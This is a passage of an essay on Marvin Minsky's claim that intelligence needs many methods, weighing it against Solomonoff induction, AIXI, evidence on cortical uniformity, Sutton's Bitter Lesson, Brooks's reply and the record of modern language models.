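Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, turned the preference for short programs into a complete theory of prediction in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it with a universal computer $U$ that runs a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is

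$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, except those that only add useless bits to the end of a shorter program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Solomonoff's method predicts what comes after $x$ by comparing $M$ for the possible continuations.

Suppose the data so far are a hundred 1s, and only two programs fit. One has 10 bits and prints 1s forever, while the other has 20 bits and switches to 0s after the first hundred. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is a 1. If a 0 appears instead, the first program no longer fits, and only the second remains in the sum.

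The method's main attraction is a limit on its total error. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the whole infinite sequence, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left|1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right| \le K \ln 2$$

Here $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the method gave to the symbol that came next. If $K$ is 1,000, the shortfalls add up to at most 693, however long the sequence is.

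A similar limit on the number of wrong guesses has a short proof. Suppose the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the method always guesses the more probable one. When it is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most a half, so $M$ of the data falls by at least half. But the program that produces the data always fits it, so $M$ can never fall below $2^{-K}$. The method therefore makes at most $K$ wrong guesses. Solomonoff proved a related result for sequences that involve chance.

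Rathmanner and Hutter add that if any computable method predicts well in some environment, Solomonoff's does too. That includes any society of methods Minsky might have designed, since someone could write the whole society as one long program. But the guarantee allows more mistakes as the shortest description of the world gets longer. If that description takes a billion bits, the guarantee allows a billion mistakes, so the method may not predict well soon enough for practical tasks, such as a child crossing a road.

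More seriously, nobody can compute $M$. That would require knowing which programs will eventually print $x$. Some run forever without printing it, and Alan Turing proved in effect that no procedure can identify them all. A computer can keep adjusting its estimate by running more programs for longer. But according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), these estimates converge only in the limit, and any given step may not bring them closer to the right values.

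Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from predictions to actions. His model, AIXI, describes an ideal decision-maker that receives observations $o$ and rewards $r$ and chooses actions $a$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

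The last sum covers every program $q$ that could be the environment, given everything that has happened, and gives more weight to programs with shorter length $\ell(q)$. The brackets hold the total reward from now on. Across all possible futures, the alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maximums select the best action at each later step. AIXI is even harder to compute than $M$. Hutter had thought a computer could at least approach its choices in the limit, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that this is true only of a version that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward.

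Hutter argues that ideal rational behaviour could have a simple description, just as a one-line formula generates an endlessly detailed fractal. He grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, so he doesn't dispute Minsky's claim about minds. But defining the best behaviour briefly doesn't provide a short method for producing it. Perfect chess also has a short definition, but it requires a full search, which Minsky had reckoned no computer could finish in a reasonable time. Hutter's colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. They made it by combining a prediction method from data compression with a search method that had succeeded in computer Go.

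Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program can come close to Solomonoff's ideal. Given any computable predictor, one can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. Any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$.

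This is probably the closest mathematics comes to "there is no trick". However, a complex program need not contain many different methods. Legg also constructed a predictor that is almost as short as his theorem allows. It runs all the programs up to a certain length and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Nearly all its complexity is in a single enormous number, which records how many of those programs never stop printing. Legg's theorem therefore requires a powerful predictor to contain a lot of information, but that information could be one number, a billion learned weights, or a thousand of Minsky's agents.

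### Minsky on algorithmic probability

Late in life, Minsky praised Solomonoff's theory of algorithmic probability in terms that seem to contradict his own argument that intelligence needs many methods. At *The Limits of Understanding*, a panel at the World Science Festival in New York on 4 June 2010, he called it "the most important discovery since Gödel" and said everybody should learn it and spend the rest of their lives working on it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had developed similar ideas, was also on the panel. *Algorithmic Information Forecastability* (Amigo, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, 2023) quotes Minsky's remarks at length.

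The remark is genuine. Chaitin recalls it in Mind Matters' *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* (2021), although he places the panel about a year before Minsky's death and it actually took place more than five years before. Some versions, such as the one on the *Algorithmic Information Theory* page of Hutter's website, omit Minsky's important warning that the theory has "one problem", that its predictions would take an infinite amount of work to calculate. Minsky wanted people to look for practical approximations, which he thought would predict better than anything available at the time.

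This fits his claim about machines fairly well. His main objection to fully general methods had been the amount of computation they need, and Solomonoff's theory needs the most. A theory of prediction also doesn't explain how to choose goals, describe a problem or notice that one is stuck. Minsky still preferred to divide single concepts into many. Barone (2010), in *World Science Festival*, reports that on the same panel he insisted consciousness was 26 distinct problems under one name.

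The comment fits his claim about research much less well. After decades of warning against putting everyone on one approach, Minsky was telling everyone to do just that. Chaitin says Minsky liked to be provocative, which is a reasonable explanation for a comment at the end of a public discussion. But Minsky also expected the approximations to be better than existing methods, not just add to them. If he was right, a single mathematical idea could guide much of the work of building an intelligent machine, which is more than he usually conceded to the people he accused of physics envy.

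### Choosing among methods

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the general problem of choosing a method. Given a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance, the task is to find a rule that uses each problem's features to pick the algorithm that will do best on it. This is close to Minsky's idea of a critic and selector, except that the chosen algorithm usually runs alone from start to finish.

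People have tested this idea thoroughly on satisfiability, or SAT. The problem is to find out whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A program that does this is called a solver. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Frank Hutter and colleagues (2011) observe that no solver is best on every formula. Their system, also called SATzilla, learns from past runs to predict how long each of its solvers will take on a new formula, and chooses one based on those predictions. In the 2007 SAT Competition, versions of it won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

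A selector can be simple. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) describes one that finds the training formulas most similar to a new formula and uses the solvers' results on them to choose a solver. Its designers called it more efficient and much simpler than SATzilla. Minsky worried that single methods depend on a measure of similarity, and this selector also depends on one, but the measure only has to be good enough to choose a solver.

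SAT suits collections of solvers unusually well, though. The solvers all accept the same formulas, so they don't need to translate between representations, which Minsky considered one of the hardest parts of his design. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Many solvers would settle every formula if they had unlimited time, so the collection mostly saves time rather than solving problems that no single solver could.

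A small calculation shows what the benefit depends on. Suppose methods A and B each solve 60 problems out of 100, and 30 of these are the same. Then 30 problems yield to both methods, 30 only to A, 30 only to B, and 10 to neither. A perfect selector solves 90. Tossing a coin solves the 30 shared problems and half of the other 60, which makes 60, no better than using one method throughout. If the selector is right three times in four when the choice matters, it solves $30 + 0.75 \times 60 = 75$. In general, with $s$ problems that both methods solve, $d$ that only one solves, and a selector that is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the number solved is

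$$s + qd$$

If A and B solve the same 60 problems, $d$ is zero and even a perfect selector gains nothing. A single new method that solves 92 problems beats every way of choosing between A and B.

Selection also becomes harder to justify when one method is much better. Suppose A solves 80 problems and B solves 40, again with 30 in common. A perfect selector still solves 90, but one that is right three times in four solves 75, which is worse than always using A. It has to be right more than five times in six to do better than A alone. If the machine can recognise a correct answer, it can instead run both methods and keep whichever answer works, which solves all 90 but takes up to twice the computation.

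A designer has to find out how often the methods fail on the same problems, how accurately a program can choose between them, how much computation that choice takes, and how well the best single method does with the same resources. These quantities can't be derived from a theorem. They depend on which problems the machine will face and how much structure those problems share, and they change whenever someone improves a method. A portfolio that was worth building when its best method solved 60 of 100 problems may be pointless once a new method solves 92, and worthwhile again if another method solves the remaining eight.

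## Does the brain run on one method or many?

Minsky took his main evidence for many methods from anatomy rather than mathematics. In his December 2007 talk, he contrasted the brain's some 400 centres with theories that have six processes. He compared the centres to separate computers or databases, and said that switching them all on at once would cause an "enormous traffic jam". In his April 2008 handout, he listed several drawbacks of a larger brain besides its energy use. It takes longer to grow, reacts more slowly and makes birth more difficult. He concluded that a larger brain would be a handicap unless each increase in size came with some major improvement in processing.

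The brain's burden on the body is good evidence that its tissue is useful, but all 400 centres could still use the same few processes. The brain supports Minsky's conclusion only if its centres differ in how they work as well as in what they do. Neuroscientists have argued about this for decades, mostly about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning.

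### One circuit, repeated

In 1957 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle began to describe the neocortex as a collection of columns, small groups of cells that run through all six of its layers. He later proposed that every column carries out the same basic operation. On this view, one area processes vision and another processes sound because they receive different inputs. But Mountcastle didn't specify the operation, as *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model* (2025) points out.

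Jeff Hawkins invented the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience. His company, Numenta, developed a theory in which cortical columns learn by predicting their next input. In the version he and his colleagues published in 2019, which *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) summarises, each column learns models of complete objects. A person touching a cup with several fingers would therefore use many models of the cup at once.

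In the 2007 talk, Minsky rejected Hawkins's earlier theory by name. He called it "just sort of a uniform way to do everything" and said that people do not work like that.

In *Confusing cortical columns*, a contributor to Numenta's forum defends the uniform view with two of Mountcastle's arguments. The first is that the human cortex grew too fast to evolve many new functions. The contributor allows only tens of thousands of years for this growth, but the human brain took two or three million years to roughly triple in size. The second, better argument is that people easily learn things that had no survival value when the brain evolved. Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a brain region to have evolved for reading, yet most people can learn to read. However, reading could depend on several older mechanisms working together.

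Hawkins's followers compared columns across mammals in *Cortical Columns Across Species* (2025) and concluded that the differences probably reflect experience and ecological demands rather than function. They were already committed to the theory, however, and differences between species are a separate matter from differences between areas of one brain. They also noted that visual acuity increases with the size of the primary visual cortex. This weakens Minsky's argument from cost, because more of the same tissue may be worth having.

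Mountcastle was more cautious than some of his followers. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he wrote that columns are basically similar within one large division of the cortex, but may vary between divisions in their cells, connections and processing. In his 2008 handout, Minsky quotes a later remark by Mountcastle that the cortex's operations "are not identical between different areas in the same brain."

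Minsky accepted that columns exist and compared them to flip-flops, the computer circuits that are always either on or off, whatever the quirks of the transistors inside. He suggested that columns similarly protect high-level thinking from the details of individual neurons. If he was right, the brain could have identical columns and still think in many ways, just as a chess program and a spreadsheet can run on identical flip-flops. But Hawkins's claim is about how columns learn, and if they all learn by the same procedure, then that one procedure has acquired nearly everything a person knows.

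### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The most famous evidence for a shared procedure comes from ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets to remove the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex through connections the surgery had left intact.

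In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) showed the rewired ferrets striped patterns at different angles. In a normal ferret's visual cortex, each cell prefers lines at a certain angle. Cells with the same preference lie together, and the preferred angle changes steadily around points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex had a map of this kind, and its cells were as sharply tuned as those in the visual cortex. The same patterns produced no response in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

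The new map was less orderly, though, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The long-range connections between cells were patchier and more regular than in normal auditory cortex, but less so than in visual cortex. The input had changed the wiring of the auditory cortex a great deal, but had not made it identical to visual cortex.

In another experiment the researchers rewired only one side of the brain, to find out whether the animals experienced the signals as light. They trained ferrets to go one way when the normal side received a light and the other way when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that they would have gone the other way if the light had seemed like a sound. The ferrets could also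 tell coarse stripes from fine ones using the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals lost most of their ability to detect these lights, which showed that this cortex had been processing the visual signals.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but draw a narrower conclusion. The visual and auditory areas already have a similar basic design. In both, signals arrive in the fourth layer, circuits within the cortex amplify them, and neighbouring cells inhibit one another. The auditory area may therefore have applied its usual operations to a new input. Nobody knows whether the experiment would work in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. The ferrets also didn't need a map of angles to detect a light, so the behavioural test doesn't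 establish that they used the map.

Makin and Krakauer also discuss babies who have strokes around the time of birth. Most have lifelong disabilities, though they should recover well if young cortex could take on any job. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but their language activity appears in the matching areas on the right, which already take some part in language in healthy people.

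This is a serious problem for the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything. It is less of a problem for the idea of a common procedure, because Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by operations that the two sensory areas share. So the ferret experiments support a common procedure for early vision and hearing, but are little evidence about planning or language.

### How different are the areas?

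The best-known modern map of the cortex seems at first to favour Minsky. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) combined several kinds of brain scan from 210 healthy young adults. They drew a border wherever the structure of the cortex, its connections or its activity changed sharply, and found 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new.

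That makes 360 areas altogether. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* compares several atlases, including one that adds 54 regions beneath the cortex, for a total of 414. This is very close to Minsky's figure, but it counts most areas twice, once on each side of the brain. The other atlases in the comparison range from 90 to 463 regions, and Korbinian Brodmann's map from the early twentieth century had only 43 cortical areas, according to *Pioneers of modern brain research*. The number depends heavily on the method and on how finely researchers choose to divide the brain.

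The border between two brain areas also doesn't show what kind of computation each one does. Discover's *what does any part of the brain do* suggested that most areas might do the same processing on different inputs, but said that nobody knew yet.

Neurons differ between areas of the cortex. Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, recorded from 483 neurons of marmosets, which are small monkeys, in the primary visual cortex and the lateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and attention. A typical excitatory cell needed a current of 25 picoamperes to fire in the visual area and 85 in the prefrontal area. One class of inhibitory cells showed the opposite pattern, needing 175 picoamperes in the visual area and 77.5 in the prefrontal area. The prefrontal cortex is therefore not just a less sensitive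 version of the visual cortex. Gene activity also differs between areas. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, which covers more than three million cells from nine regions of the human cortex, describes receptors whose components change between sensory areas and areas that combine the senses.

But different cells can still take part in the same kind of computation. Suppose a circuit's activity at each step is a fraction $a$ of its previous activity plus some new input $u_t$:

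$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t$$

If $a$ is 0.5, about 0.1% of a signal remains after ten steps, so the circuit mainly tracks its current input. If $a$ is 0.99, about 90% remains, and the circuit works as a short-term memory. A biologist might find two kinds of tissue with different jobs where a mathematician would see one equation with two settings, so Minsky and Hawkins could each cite such a result as support for his view.

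Recent work has not settled how far Minsky's argument applies to the cortex. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) argues that the main cell types and patterns of connection are largely the same across cortical areas and mammals, and that a single kind of algorithm may lie behind them. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, a model network that learned to predict its future input developed connections remarkably like those in the visual cortex of mice. This is some evidence for a single algorithm, but it covers only one area in one species.

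On the other side, *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the cortex reuses certain circuit patterns but varies them from area to area, so a single standard circuit is a useful simplification but not an adequate complete theory. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* adds that cortical columns have no clear boundaries.

A study of mice doesn't fully support either side. Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and their colleagues analysed recordings from 43 regions of the cortex while the animals all did the same task. In the main sensory areas, neurons tended to specialise. Elsewhere, most neurons responded to many different things, and few duplicated one another, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. This doesn't look much like 400 separate computers. But the researchers could tell with surprising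 accuracy which part of the cortex a neuron came from by looking at its responses, so the areas were not interchangeable.

Minsky's case is stronger outside the cortex. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and is wired very differently from the cortex. In the textbook account, it learns from error signals that arrive on dedicated fibres, while the basal ganglia learn from bursts of dopamine that signal unexpected rewards. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) notes that Mountcastle did not extend his theory to the cerebellum, but argues that the cerebellum and the neocortex share the same abstract network layout. Even if they do, two networks with the same layout can learn from different signals.

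The brain therefore probably learns in several ways. But a handful of learning systems, each serving many areas, would be much closer to the six-process theories that Minsky dismissed than to 400 separate methods.

### A network that separated faces from objects

Patches of human cortex respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. One explanation is that evolution built a special mechanism for faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning alone could produce this specialization. They trained some neural networks to identify individual faces, some to categorize objects, and some to do both.

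Networks trained to recognize only faces or only objects did badly at the other task. Minsky would have expected this, since a representation that suits one goal often hides what matters for another. Networks trained on both tasks learned to do both, and the researchers disabled different units in them to find out which task each one served. The early layers did general visual work for both tasks, but the later layers had largely split into one group of units for faces and another for objects. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." The team found the same tendency, to varying degrees, with other visual categories.

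So a single learning procedure can produce specialised parts that nobody designed, and a brain with many specialised areas could have got them the same way. The experiment also supports part of Minsky's view, because the division appeared when the network was trained only to do both tasks well. Kanwisher concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like."

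The experiment has two limitations as a model of the brain. The researchers chose the tasks and supplied the correct answers, whereas a child has to discover many of the tasks worth learning. And both halves of the network were doing visual recognition with the same kind of units. Minsky meant something broader by different methods, such as logic and analogy, and a split between faces and objects is no evidence that those would separate as easily. (Researchers have since looked for more varied mechanisms inside language models.)

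Specialisation in the brain may not be permanent. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* examines cells in macaque monkeys that respond to faces. When a face appears, these cells first represent it with a general code that would also work for other objects, then quickly switch together to a code specific to faces. Minsky thought rapid changes of representation like this made people resourceful, although this one happens within one group of cells instead of between two centres.

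### Brains and machines

Whichever side is right about the brain, evolution worked under limits that engineers don't have. The human genome can hold about six billion bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or more than 10,000 for each bit. Genes can't specify each connection separately, so evolution had to reuse the same instructions, whether or not a repeated circuit was the best design. Minsky made a related point in 2007, when he said that a child knows ten million things but that evolution could store only a few thousand lessons in the genes.

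If the cortex did turn out to be uniform, that might reflect the small size of the genome, a limit engineers don't face. They can copy billions of trained weights from one machine to another in minutes, or give each part of a machine its own design. So a uniform cortex would not show that one repeated circuit is the best way to build a machine. Minsky's inference from many brain centres to many methods in machines has the same weakness.

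## Can one general learning method acquire all the others?

A machine could have many methods without anyone designing them if it began with a single way of learning and used it to acquire the rest. Alan Turing proposed something like this in 1950, when he suggested that engineers build a "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Minsky called such a device a baby machine. In the 2005 draft of his chapter on common sense, he described the idea as an old and popular dream and explained why he thought it would fail if the machine started with almost nothing.

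### Why Minsky expected baby machines to stall

People had already built several baby machines, but according to Minsky, each one made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. One of his examples was AM, a program that Lenat wrote in the 1970s, before he started Cyc. AM began with about a hundred simple mathematical ideas, mostly about sets, and looked for interesting ways to change and combine them. It got as far as prime numbers but produced little of value afterward. Lenat later concluded that AM had done well at first largely because of its notation. It stored each idea as a short Lisp program, and a small change to such a program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. This happened less often as the ideas grew more complicated, and AM could not invent a better notation for them.

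Minsky suspected that most of these projects had stopped because they failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge. He quoted a 1959 remark by John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that a machine can probably discover an abstraction only if it can represent the abstraction fairly simply. For example, a program limited to "and" and "or" is very unlikely to discover the idea "at least ten of these twenty statements are true", because the idea is enormously long when written that way.

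He also thought that improvement gets harder as a machine improves. Most changes to something that already works well make it worse, and the more its parts interact, the more side effects each change has. Suppose a change to one part has a 10% chance of harming each part that depends on it. The change does no harm 73% of the time if three parts depend on it, but only about 0.5% of the time if fifty do. Minsky thought this might be why animals have separate organs, which can change without disrupting one another much.

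The argument works well for evolution, where changes are random, but less well for neural networks. Training a network involves calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the total error, including through side effects in the rest of the network. Side effects can again go undetected when a trained network has to learn something new, because the calculation no longer includes the examples that would show damage to its older skills.

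In the draft chapter, an imaginary entrepreneur suggests another way to give a machine knowledge, using a program that extracts it from the web. Minsky found this tempting but thought that web pages leave out what a reader has to know to understand them. He gave the example of a story like those in children's books, in which Mary is invited to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. A reader understands that it is probably a birthday party, that Mary needs a present, that presents cost money, and that she has none, because coins would have rattled. Minsky argued that people hardly ever write these things down, because everyone knows them.

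A programmer in the same chapter proposes very large neural networks. Minsky agreed they could learn useful things but expected them "to never develop much cleverness", because they hold all their knowledge as numbers. He thought they could not represent the concepts needed to understand those numbers until somebody gave them higher levels that reflect on the lower ones.

Minsky rejected only the plan of starting from scratch. A human baby, he wrote, begins life with intricate ways to learn and to construct new ways to think, and he invited anyone who disagreed to "try teaching your kitten to read and write". A kitten can grow up in the same house as a child and never learn to read, so experience alone is not enough. But the child may have more of the same mechanisms rather than a greater variety of them, since a person's cortex has about sixty times as many neurons as a cat's.

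### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about two pages. He argued that the main lesson from seventy years of AI is that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He took his evidence from four fields.

- In chess, most researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on special hardware and a very deep search.
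- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using the game's special features. Success came twenty years after chess, from search combined with programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, a US Defense Department competition in the 1970s included programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical programs that did much more computation beat them, and neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.
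- In vision, early researchers had programs look for edges, simple solids or other features that people had chosen. Neural networks that assume very little about images now do much better.

The robot that led Minsky to his theory used vision methods of the kind that lost.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose that built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a general one with $k$ times as much computation, and that the computation a researcher can afford doubles every $T$ years. The general program will catch up after

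$$t = T \log_2 k$$

years. If the knowledge is worth a hundredfold increase in computation and $T$ is two years, this takes about 13 years. Most research projects end much sooner, so each researcher gains by building knowledge in, even if the field loses by it.

This calculation assumes that knowledge gives only a head start. If knowledge made a program a hundred times as efficient at every scale, a researcher who used both knowledge and computation would always be ahead. Sutton admits that the two don't have to conflict, but he claims that they do in practice, because built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it less able to use extra computation, and because researchers become attached to the knowledge they build in. Minsky's investment principle describes the same attachment, but here the principle is an argument against the kind of research he wanted.

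Sutton describes minds much as Minsky does. He calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents. But he concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can find this complexity for themselves, not the complexity itself. So the two men disagree mainly about where a machine's variety should come from. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, so he doesn't offer a single trick either.

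His examples are selective and slightly simplify the history. The 1997 chess machine also used a library of openings and a way of scoring positions that grandmasters had helped to tune. Success is also much easier to measure in all four fields than in a task like planning a party, because a game has a winner and anyone can check a transcript or a label.

### Where the human work went

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had moved human ingenuity to a different part of AI work rather than removing it. Brooks was known for insect-like robots, one of the eight approaches on Minsky's list. He pointed out that people still have to choose a network's structure and collect and label the training examples.

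Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, which had transformed image recognition. Its designers make it apply the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so it can recognise a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would be pedantic and take vastly more computation. He also thought these networks needed more built-in knowledge, because one of them had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. No person would do that, he wrote, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

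In 2020 a group at Google tested the example of convolution by cutting pictures into squares and giving them to a network that had to learn for itself how the squares were related. With about a million training pictures it did worse than convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did as well or better. More data made up for the lack of convolution's built-in assumption, much as Sutton would expect. People still chose the squares, the size of the network and the training procedure, so Brooks was right that design work remains. But these choices are very different from the logic, analogy and knowledge about birthday parties that Minsky had wanted designers to supply.

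Brooks also objected to the amount of data and power that learning requires. A network may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He added that chips were improving more slowly, and that by some reports the doubling time was lengthening from one year to twenty. If the doubling time $T$ is twenty years, a hundredfold advantage from built-in knowledge lasts 133 years.

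Companies got around this by buying far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the industry's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years. Brooks was right, though, that the largest experiments would become too expensive for universities.

### Learning from people or from experience

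Sutton doubts that *The Bitter Lesson* is a reason to build ever larger language models, though many people cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that language models use massive amounts of computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

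Sutton's main complaint was that a language model learns what a person would say but never finds out from the world whether that was right. He argued that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. Patel replied that companies also train these models to solve mathematical problems, and that one had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but he thought the physical world was different because a learner there has to find out what its actions lead to.

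In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) instead want AI agents that keep learning for months or years, act on the world as well as talk, and get their rewards from what happens. If experts judge a machine's advice before anyone has tried it, the machine can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. The user would still choose the goal, and a neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a suitable mix of measurements.

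They also warn that a machine that only imitates people will inherit their mistakes. A machine trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's laws. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing them against the world.

Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

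Minsky's objection to reinforcement learning was that it needs better credit assignment. Sutton had worked on this for decades, and his best-known answer is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total reward it can expect from a situation $s$. When it moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it calculates

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

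If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, $\delta$ is 0.2, and the program strengthens that choice at once. A forty-move game therefore gives it forty signals, instead of the single one Newell had worried about. But the signals are only as accurate as the estimates. This simple form of the method also credits single moves, whereas Minsky wanted to credit the earlier decision about how to approach the whole problem.

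Sutton's deepest disagreement with Minsky may be about animals. He told Patel that if people understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer". Minsky used the example of a kitten to argue the opposite. Patel brought up seal hunting in the Arctic, which no individual could work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning. Even if it is small biologically, it may account for most of what people can do and squirrels can't.

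In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. AI companies work on the same assumption. OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits major investments in both pretraining, which is mostly text prediction, and reinforcement learning. Sutton had said that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly in practice, because people get locked into it. So far, no system that learned without human text has come close to language models across a wide range of tasks.

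### How Minsky's predictions turned out

In 2008 Minsky complained that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise the objects in a typical room or answer questions that a four-year-old can. This was a fair description at the time, and he thought that machines would need large bodies of common-sense knowledge and many different ways to think before they could do these things. Neural networks have since learned to do all three from labelled pictures and ordinary text, without being given a list of ways to think. In his 2005 chapter he gave a harder list of things that no machine could yet do, which included reading a book, cleaning a house and baby-sitting. Language models can now read a book, but people don't trust them to baby-sit.

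He was also wrong about everyday stories. Present-day language models easily explain why Mary shook her piggy bank. They may have read the answer, since Minsky told this story in print for decades, but they do just as well with new stories of the same kind. They learn to do this by predicting text. During training, the network gives a probability to each possible next word $w_t$, based on the words before it, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

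$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose the story continues, "Mary had no money." A network that gave "money" a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that word, while one that gave it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about ten. Over billions of sentences, the weights with the lowest total loss are those that make the network predict as if full piggy banks rattle and presents cost money. Minsky was right that people leave such facts out, but he didn't foresee how much a learner could work out from what they write next.

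Minsky's record on grammar is mixed. He and his colleagues conceded in 2004 that statistical programs were good at parsing, although his matrix seemed to assign it to rules. But in 2008 he still wrote that statistical and connectionist representations make it hard to represent relations among three things, such as the giver, receiver and gift in "Charles gave Joan the book". He preferred semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links connect concepts. Language models keep track of who gave what to whom without a separate parser or a hand-designed semantic network, so this objection failed too.

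Minsky's worst prediction was that very large networks would never become very clever. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

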